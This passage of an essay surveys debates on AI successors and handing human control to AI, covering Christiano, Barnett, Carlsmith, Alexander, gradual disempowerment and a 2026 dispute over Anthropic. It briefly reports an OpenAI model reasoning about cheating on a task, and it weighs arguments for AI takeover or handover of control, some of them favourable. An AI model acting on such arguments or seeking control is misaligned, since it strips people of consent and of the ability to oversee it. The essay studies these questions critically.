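2. Test whether the simulated people are "nice", meaning that in our position they would hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction.
3. If they are, show them the real world and give them control.

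If every civilisation did this, they would swap worlds, and Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. The test stops selfish civilisations from keeping their own world and gaining somebody else's. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times as many resources. We also have a selfish reason to take part, because we may be in a simulation ourselves, and our willingness to hand over control would get us out.

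One commenter pointed out that niceness is hard to test, because the simulated people must both hand over their world and check that whoever receives it would be just as careful, and so on down the chain. We can't just run the whole chain to see what happens, because a perfect simulation of a civilisation includes every simulation that civilisation runs, so control could pass only to civilisations with less computing power. The alternative is to use partial simulations to predict what aliens would do, which the commenter thought might be about as hard as aligning AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution would have the resources to test the aliens under a huge range of conditions, and could recruit some of them to explain the rest.

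Christiano acknowledges that this is hopeless as an engineering plan, but the thought experiment makes it hard to believe that only humans could build a good future. A civilisation that evolved as we did, but on a planet 10% smaller, would surely not be worth less because of its planet's size. But an AI that engineers train to do useful work has a very different history from both that civilisation and ours.

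### Working the test with numbers

Let A be the value of a future with aligned AI, E the value if humans die out and leave nothing behind, and S the value of the successor's future. The successor passes if:

S > 0.9A + 0.1E

With A at 1 and E at 0, the bar is 0.9. Christiano guessed that unaligned AI in general would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, or 0.25 on this scale. He added that more thought could move his estimate down to zero or above 90%. An average of 0.25 is far below the bar, but some unaligned AIs could still pass. If just over a quarter of them were worth 0.95 and the rest nothing, the average would be about 0.25. It would be difficult to identify the ones that pass before handing over the world.

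The value of extinction, E, may not be zero either. One commenter argued that if valuable alien life could otherwise arise in the space an AI would occupy, a worthless AI that expanded through it would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. The bar rises to 0.95 if alien life makes E 0.5, and to 0.99 if it makes E 0.9. These increases are small because the gamble includes only a 10% chance of extinction. A positive E matters more when judging an AI that makes only paperclips, because its future, worth 0, is then worse than extinction rather than equal to it. That future could even have negative value if, as another commenter feared, the AI built huge numbers of worker minds that felt pain because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour.

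The deaths that Christiano leaves aside could matter more than the aliens. Suppose A is 1, E is 0 again, and killing everyone alive counts as a further loss of D. The gamble has a 10% chance of causing that loss, while a successor that kills everyone makes it certain, so the bar becomes 0.9 + 0.9D. If D is more than one-ninth, such a successor can pass only by building a better future than aligned AI would.

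Several commenters thought the question was confused, because we would judge the successor by our own values, so any AI we approved of would have to be aligned. The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it buys apples when the user would have preferred oranges. A simulated civilisation might share many of our values without trying to do what we want. But the commenters are right that we would approve of a successor only if it shared some of our values, as Soares also argues.

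Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, because handing over the universe could not be undone. With aligned AI, humans could keep thinking about what makes life worth living, and could still decide to fill the universe with other kinds of minds. He therefore treats a good successor as a "plausible Plan B" in case alignment proves too hard.

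### Does it matter whose values win?

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, gives no clear reason to prefer aligned AI to unaligned AI. A total utilitarian doesn't care whose welfare it is. An AI that replaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, and satisfying its members' preferences would count as much as satisfying ours. Aligned AI would be better only if it were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, and Barnett doubts both.

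He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, about 530 million years ago. Several leading theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that AIs could also do. Even an AI devoted to paperclips might get real satisfaction from each one, much as a person does from a luxury watch. The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because both species are animals that have to find food and avoid injury, and software need not be anything like that. But this doubt applies to aligned AIs too, so it gives a total utilitarian little reason to prefer them to unaligned ones.

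On the second point, Barnett notes that few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as they do with farm animals, and many would rather preserve wilderness than build data centres full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs were cheaper to run, as it would in a world run by unaligned AIs.

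A commenter who works on AI safety replied that this overlooks the main source of value. Someone deliberately creating good lives could produce vastly more welfare per unit of computing power than economic activity ever would as a by-product, so a small fraction of resources used altruistically could produce more value than all the rest. Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether the motive is selfish or generous. That is true, but selfish people have no reason to create billions of happy strangers. For a total utilitarian, the choice between humans and AIs therefore depends on which would be more likely to do so on purpose.

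Another commenter used a toy model to argue that humans would give your values more weight than an unaligned AI would. Suppose a million value systems are compatible with human moral concepts, and humanity holds a random thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives your values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the whole million, so on average it gives yours a weight of one in a million. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the unaligned AI's values are drawn independently of humanity's. If there were a 50% chance that the AI picked up humanity's values from its training, the average weight would be about one in two thousand, and the thousandfold advantage would shrink to twofold.

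Barnett also asked, much as Hanson does, why the same argument doesn't apply to our grandchildren, and noted that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. The commenter would be unhappy if later generations came to glorify war and slavery, but expects to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

### Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander doesn't think welfare is enough to make a future without humans valuable. On Astral Codex Ten, he lists what he would want from our successors, starting with consciousness, because a universe without it might be a total loss.

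He would also be happier to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same model already run at once, but if they worked together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He hopes successors would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. AIs might have no art if art comes mainly from people's urge to show off to one another, and human music may be an accident of how our brains work.

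A hive mind that felt the same intense bliss forever could satisfy a total utilitarian while failing Alexander's requirement of individuality and Yudkowsky's of a capacity for boredom. So people who agree that successors must be conscious can still disagree about whether a particular future would be wonderful or nearly worthless. Alexander also requires that successors not replace us by force. This condition concerns how they come to power rather than what they do afterwards, so even a civilisation of brilliant artists could fail it.

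### Whether other humans would pass

If small differences in values are so dangerous, other people's values should worry us too, a thought Carlsmith pursues in *An even deeper atheism*. He traces fragility to extremal Goodhart, in which two standards that agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone takes one of them to the extreme. On most moral views, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who wants above all to prevent suffering, might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

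Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a single perfect experience repeated forever, or with a life of convincing illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future built on their values would be nearly worthless. We can hope they would change their minds on reflection, but that is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with bad goals because their motives will be tangled and could settle in almost any direction as they reflect. Human motives are tangled too, so the same argument could apply to people. Taken to its limit, it would mean that each of us could trust only ourselves, and perhaps only our present selves, since reading a book might change our values slightly.

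Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, values don't have to match exactly for a future to be good, and some AIs might do well enough too. He also thinks much of the worry comes from imagining a single agent with total power. People with different values live together now partly because nobody has that much power. But a balance of power among AIs would not be enough by itself, since a world divided between AIs that make only staples and AIs that make only thumbtacks would still be worthless.

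Soares thinks it shouldn't matter who builds the first superintelligence, because the aim should be a good future that doesn't depend on any one person's rule. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a defender of this view adds that most people's selfish preferences are about their own lives, and that the universe is big enough for them to live in very different ways. This works well for someone who wants a quiet farm and someone who wants a thousand years of parties, but it helps less with the two utilitarians, who each care about what happens everywhere.

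### What models learn from human text

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, nobody knew how a powerful AI would be built, and it was natural to imagine its goals as drawn at random from all possible goals. Today's models begin by learning to predict human writing. Barnett expects this training to give even unaligned AIs values similar to ours, though he grants that an AI can learn human concepts without adopting human preferences.

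In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, reviewed the evidence for and against. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. But our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive, whereas language models have concepts of goodness and honesty. Training has also produced fairly reliable assistants without enormous difficulty. When engineers train a model on bad code, it can start behaving badly in general, apparently because it infers what sort of character would write such code. That is worrying, but it suggests the model draws on human ideas of character.

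On the other side, Carlsmith showed reasoning from an OpenAI model that was deciding whether to cheat on a task. The model kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" and speculated about hidden watchers. Image classifiers can also mistake a gorilla for a school bus after changes to the image that wouldn't fool a person. Carlsmith considers it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but he had not yet seen an AI reason that it should take over because it wants a world humans would find worthless.

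He thinks an AI with odd values can still be safe if it follows instructions and accepts correction, since nobody is relying on it to run the universe. A successor has to meet a higher standard because nobody would be left to correct it. An assistant's good behavior in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how it would act if it controlled a galaxy. And if AI develops as Sutton hopes, later models may be shaped much less by human writing.

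How an AI successor comes to power is also evidence of its values. Developers try to train AIs not to seize control, so if an AI did so, that training would have failed, and the AI might lack other human values too. Well-behaved models are therefore a better guide to AIs that people might choose as successors than to AIs that take over by force.

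## Reasons for humans to survive and keep control

Someone could object to AI successors replacing us even if the successors were conscious, curious and kind, and were sure to build a future as valuable as any humans would have built. People now alive have rights, and they have not agreed to be replaced. Many people are also attached to their own species. And humanity may be valuable for its own sake, in which case its end would be a loss whatever came next.

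An imaginary case helps separate these reasons. Everyone alive freely decides to have no children. They live long, happy lives, and after the last of them dies peacefully, the successors inherit the Earth.

### Consent

If everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would be wronged, so the rights of living people would give no reason to condemn the choice. But if even one couple wanted a child and everyone else stopped them, that couple would have a serious complaint. One opponent of successionism imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. No chimp dies early, but the llamas have made a decision that belonged to the chimps. A real succession would probably be more like this than like a unanimous choice by eight billion people.

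The interests of living people don't always favour caution, though. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that total utilitarians should prefer aligned AI, cites the economist Chad Jones's models of how much extinction risk is worth taking for the wealth AI might bring. In models where extra wealth keeps much of its value as people get richer, even a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth it. Where that value falls faster, the acceptable risk is much lower, unless AI also lengthens lives. But a gamble that is good for people on average can still wrong those who would have refused it, and an AI company has no authority to accept it for them.

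### Attachment to one's own kind

The same opponent of successionism admits that it would be hard to show that biological humans are objectively necessary for a good world. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

She says this preference is hardwired by biology. A commenter replied that his urge to hurt people who oppose him is hardwired too, and he works hard to suppress it. He is right that an instinct isn't justified just because it is biological. But most people who think hard about their love for their family still endorse it, and few would endorse an urge to hurt opponents.

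The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished what matters from the point of view of the cosmos from what matters to us. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, uses the distinction to explain why it might matter that humans, and not machines, make discoveries and write music. It matters to us, even though it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos. This is a better defence against the charge of speciesism than any claim that humans are superior, because people can favour their own without thinking that others count for less, as a parent may when rescuing their own child first.

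However, attachment gives reasons only to people who feel it. In the voluntary case, everyone has either stopped caring whether humans continue or decided that something else matters more. Some may be sad about the decision, but that doesn't make it wrong.

Attachment also doesn't require humans to stay as they are. The opponent would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next, and perhaps even a faithful computer simulation of her family's descendants. But she values her children apart from any grandchildren they may produce, so she would not skip the generations in between to reach a better result sooner. She may also have reason to fear aligned AI. One commenter thought that most people, after reflection, might come to see having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse. If they did, human values in the reflective sense would have survived, but she would have lost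 the freedom to have the kind of child she wants.

### Humanity for its own sake

If humanity is valuable for its own sake, the voluntary dying out is a loss even if nobody minds. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) discusses several versions of this view. Johann Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and thinks that anyone who responds properly to its value will want to ensure its survival. Samuel Scheffler argues that we have reasons, independent of our attachments, to extend the chain of generations. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that earlier people made grave sacrifices for the future of the species, and that we would wrong them by making those sacrifices pointless.

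Whether good successors would make up for the loss depends on what "humanity" means. Frick finds its value in capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. AI successors could have all of these. On that reading, humanity could outlive the last human, and its final value (Frick's term for value for its own sake) would give us no reason to object to being replaced.

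Finneron-Burns rejects this reading, but she doesn't think the survival of the species is enough either. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves only one man and one woman alive, unable to rebuild the population. In a second case, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and in a third, every human life is wretched. She thinks humanity has ended in all three cases, even though some humans are still alive. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacing humans with machines would end it even if the machines could do everything we can.

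Her argument for including bodies is that kinship with our own species matters to us. The value of specifically human survival then depends on attachment again, and might disappear if everyone stopped caring. To condemn the voluntary case, a defender of human survival has to show that humans in particular are valuable whether or not anyone cares about them. Frick's comparison with art may help, since a perfect copy of a cave painting lacks the history that makes the original precious. But AI successors would also be part of human history, because humans made them.

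Fanciullo thinks our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. He compares extinction, which could happen simply because the last generation lives out its lives, with a range of possible futures. Survival is better if every future life would be barely worth living, and extinction is better if every life would fall just short of that. He then moves from the first future to the second by changing one life at a time.

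Let W be the total welfare of future lives and H the extra value of humanity's existence. Survival is better than extinction whenever:

W + H > 0

If H is positive, some futures pass even though W is negative, so we would have reason to bring about more bad life than good for humanity's sake. A defender could say that H counts only when W is positive, but Fanciullo thinks any such restriction is arbitrary.

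This is a good objection to giving humanity enormous value of its own, though a modest H leads to much less troubling results. The objection also matters little to a choice between humans and good successors, since the human lives would be good too. If only welfare counts, though, it is hard to see what would be lost if successors had lives at least as good as ours.

### Is preserving the species speciesist?

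"Human species preservationism" is Barnett's name for the view that the human species matters over and above the people in it. He calls the view speciesist because it implies that an unaligned AI civilisation could not, even in principle, be as valuable as ours. He also objects that a preservationist would often accept a 100-year delay to a cure for ageing if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people who could have lived would die.

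If extinction is bad because living people would die, the delay does far more harm than good. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, far fewer than would be lost because of the delay. But a total utilitarian would accept the same delay to lower the risk from an asteroid that would leave nothing behind, because a one-point better chance of a vast future can outweigh billions of lives. So the case is mainly an objection to sacrificing living people for the distant future, and people who don't care about the species might make that sacrifice too.

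The best reply is that preserving the species can matter without overriding everything else. Frick himself allows that bad enough lives would outweigh or cancel the reason to keep humanity going. Someone could likewise accept a delay of six months but reject one of 100 years. Valuing human survival also doesn't require discounting anyone's interests. People can want humans to continue and still treat conscious AIs well, and deciding not to create an AI doesn't wrong it. The charge of speciesism would be fair against someone who wanted to destroy a flourishing AI civilisation to make room for more humans.

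### Sharing the universe

None of these reasons requires humans to have everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that would be far better than humans at turning resources into welfare. Such minds might be cheap to run, think much faster than we do, multiply in minutes and feel greater pleasure than a human brain can produce. Maximizing total welfare would then mean giving them everything and leaving humans to starve.

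Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the last division is about 99.99% as good as possible. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because the economy that digital minds make possible would be so vast. Anyone unsure which moral view is right has good reason to give up a little of their favourite outcome to make this compromise more likely.

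Bostrom had suggested an even more lopsided split in *Superintelligence* (2014). If morality required an AI to turn all accessible matter, including our bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure, it could do so everywhere except in the Milky Way. That would leave humans and other animals one galaxy to flourish in out of about a hundred billion, whereas a 0.01% share would be ten million galaxies.

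Dividing the universe between groups with different values doesn't settle disagreements about what should happen everywhere. In the discussion of the case against successionism, one commenter proposed giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary human lives and the rest to people with more exotic aims. Another objected that some conflicts have nothing to do with resources. For example, someone who can't bear animal suffering won't accept factory farms in one galaxy just because another galaxy is full of vegans.

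The harder problem is making the deal last once AIs have most of the power. An AI that wants as much as possible of something would have no reason to leave ten million galaxies alone, even if it would give up little by doing so, because it could use them to make more paperclips or more bliss.

In *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith argues that better taste in what to fill the universe with isn't enough to make an agent nicer than Clippy, the paperclip maker. An agent that wants bliss instead of paperclips may still kill people to use their atoms. Decent people also respect boundaries, such as other people's bodies and property, and tolerate others using what is theirs in ways that seem pointless. Carlsmith wants humans to extend some of this tolerance to AIs with strange values. For a split between humans and AIs to hold, the AIs would have to extend it to us too.

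Human institutions support such norms by punishing those who break them, but humans couldn't punish AIs that controlled the army and the economy. AIs might keep the deal because they rely on property rights among themselves. But they could also agree to exclude humans, as colonial powers did when they enforced contracts at home and broke treaties with the people whose land they took. So the deal would have to be made before power passed to AIs, and AIs that sincerely cared about it would have to stay strong enough afterwards to enforce it. Even then, humans would depend on AIs they couldn't remove from power.

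### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without a deal or a rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and cooperation. A government funded by taxes on workers has reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken, much as it does in states that rely on oil revenue.

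As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more jobs, each firm or ministry has a reason to use it, and those that hold back fall behind. Economic power then shapes laws and public opinion, and these changes can make it easier to replace people elsewhere. Elections might continue, but officials would depend less and less on voters. Kulveit and his colleagues think this loss of human influence could become practically irreversible, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even without a sudden takeover.

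People might not even be able to tell that this was happening. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could still vote on decisions they didn't understand, but their votes would give them little control over those decisions.

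### The case for handover

Handover means that humans deliberately give AI lasting control over the most important decisions. Some people welcome this. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster at making decisions than people. The blogger wants AIs that change their values in response to moral argument, and fears AIs that lock in the beliefs of today's humans.

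Much of the case for taking the risk rests on guesses about value. If there are moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective AIs to find them and build the best world. If there are none, the AIs could work out a compromise between the views that people would hold after reflection. If half of people would be totalists, for instance, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that the likely result of human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If both guesses are right, human control would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best world. But no evidence establishes either figure, and if human control would achieve half of that value, the case for taking the risk is much weaker.

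Bentham's Bulldog would require the AIs to meet six conditions before humans hand over most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, from their behaviour or from studying how they work inside.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to test.
- **No lock-in:** willingness to revise their values.
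- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority to humans before they make most of them.
- **Testing:** success at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period of making high-stakes decisions mostly jointly with humans.

These conditions are demanding, but they don't include the consent of the people who would give up power. Bentham's Bulldog compares handover with representative democracy, in which people already let others decide for them, but voters can remove their representatives. One proposed route to handover is to give digital minds political rights and let them come to outnumber human voters. Conscious AIs may deserve rights, but anyone who can make a million copies of a voter overnight can create a majority that votes as they want.

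The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) also raises the problem of consent. *Handing over humanity* describes an employee at a big AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought that nobody could stop superintelligence and that this was better than everyone dying. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

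Bentham's Bulldog suggests, as a partial answer, that current human values could govern nearby space while reflective AIs pursued the greatest value farther away. The essay also notes that continued human rule might disenfranchise far more beings, if most minds are digital and have no rights. That is a strong argument for giving digital minds a say, but not for ending ours. One of the essay's reasons for handover is that people might reject the AIs' moral conclusions even if they were correct. But then people would probably also refuse the handover, and the choice would be between respecting their refusal and overriding it.

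### The dispute over Dario Amodei

This argument became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that many inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei replied on X the same day that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination".

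His critics point to earlier remarks. In February 2026, he said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. But Mills also reports him saying that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

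These positions are consistent if letting AI do a job differs from letting it govern, as Amodei argues. Castro reports that Amodei's examples of jobs include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. A passenger in a driverless car hasn't given up her free will, since she still chooses where to go.

The distinction is less reassuring if Kulveit and his colleagues are right, because people could lose control through many separate decisions to automate a job, none of which looked like a handover. AI development is one of those jobs. Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing, quoted by The Straits Times, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei accepts that limits may be needed and says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he hasn't said what those limits should be.

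Not everyone accepts Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that building machines to replace people is undemocratic because nobody voted for it. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record.

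Nobody knows how common support for handover is. Dean Ball, who works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people who hold it don't always think it's good. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. These are impressions rather than survey results, and they may count people who only expect a handover along with those who want one. Williams also calls handover extremely unpopular with the public. That is plausible, but showing it would take a poll about handover itself, since people can dislike AI for many other reasons.

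Mowshowitz thinks the companies' deeper problem is that they know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI monitoring to keep humans in control and trustworthy AIs ahead of untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz thinks this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that is better than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.
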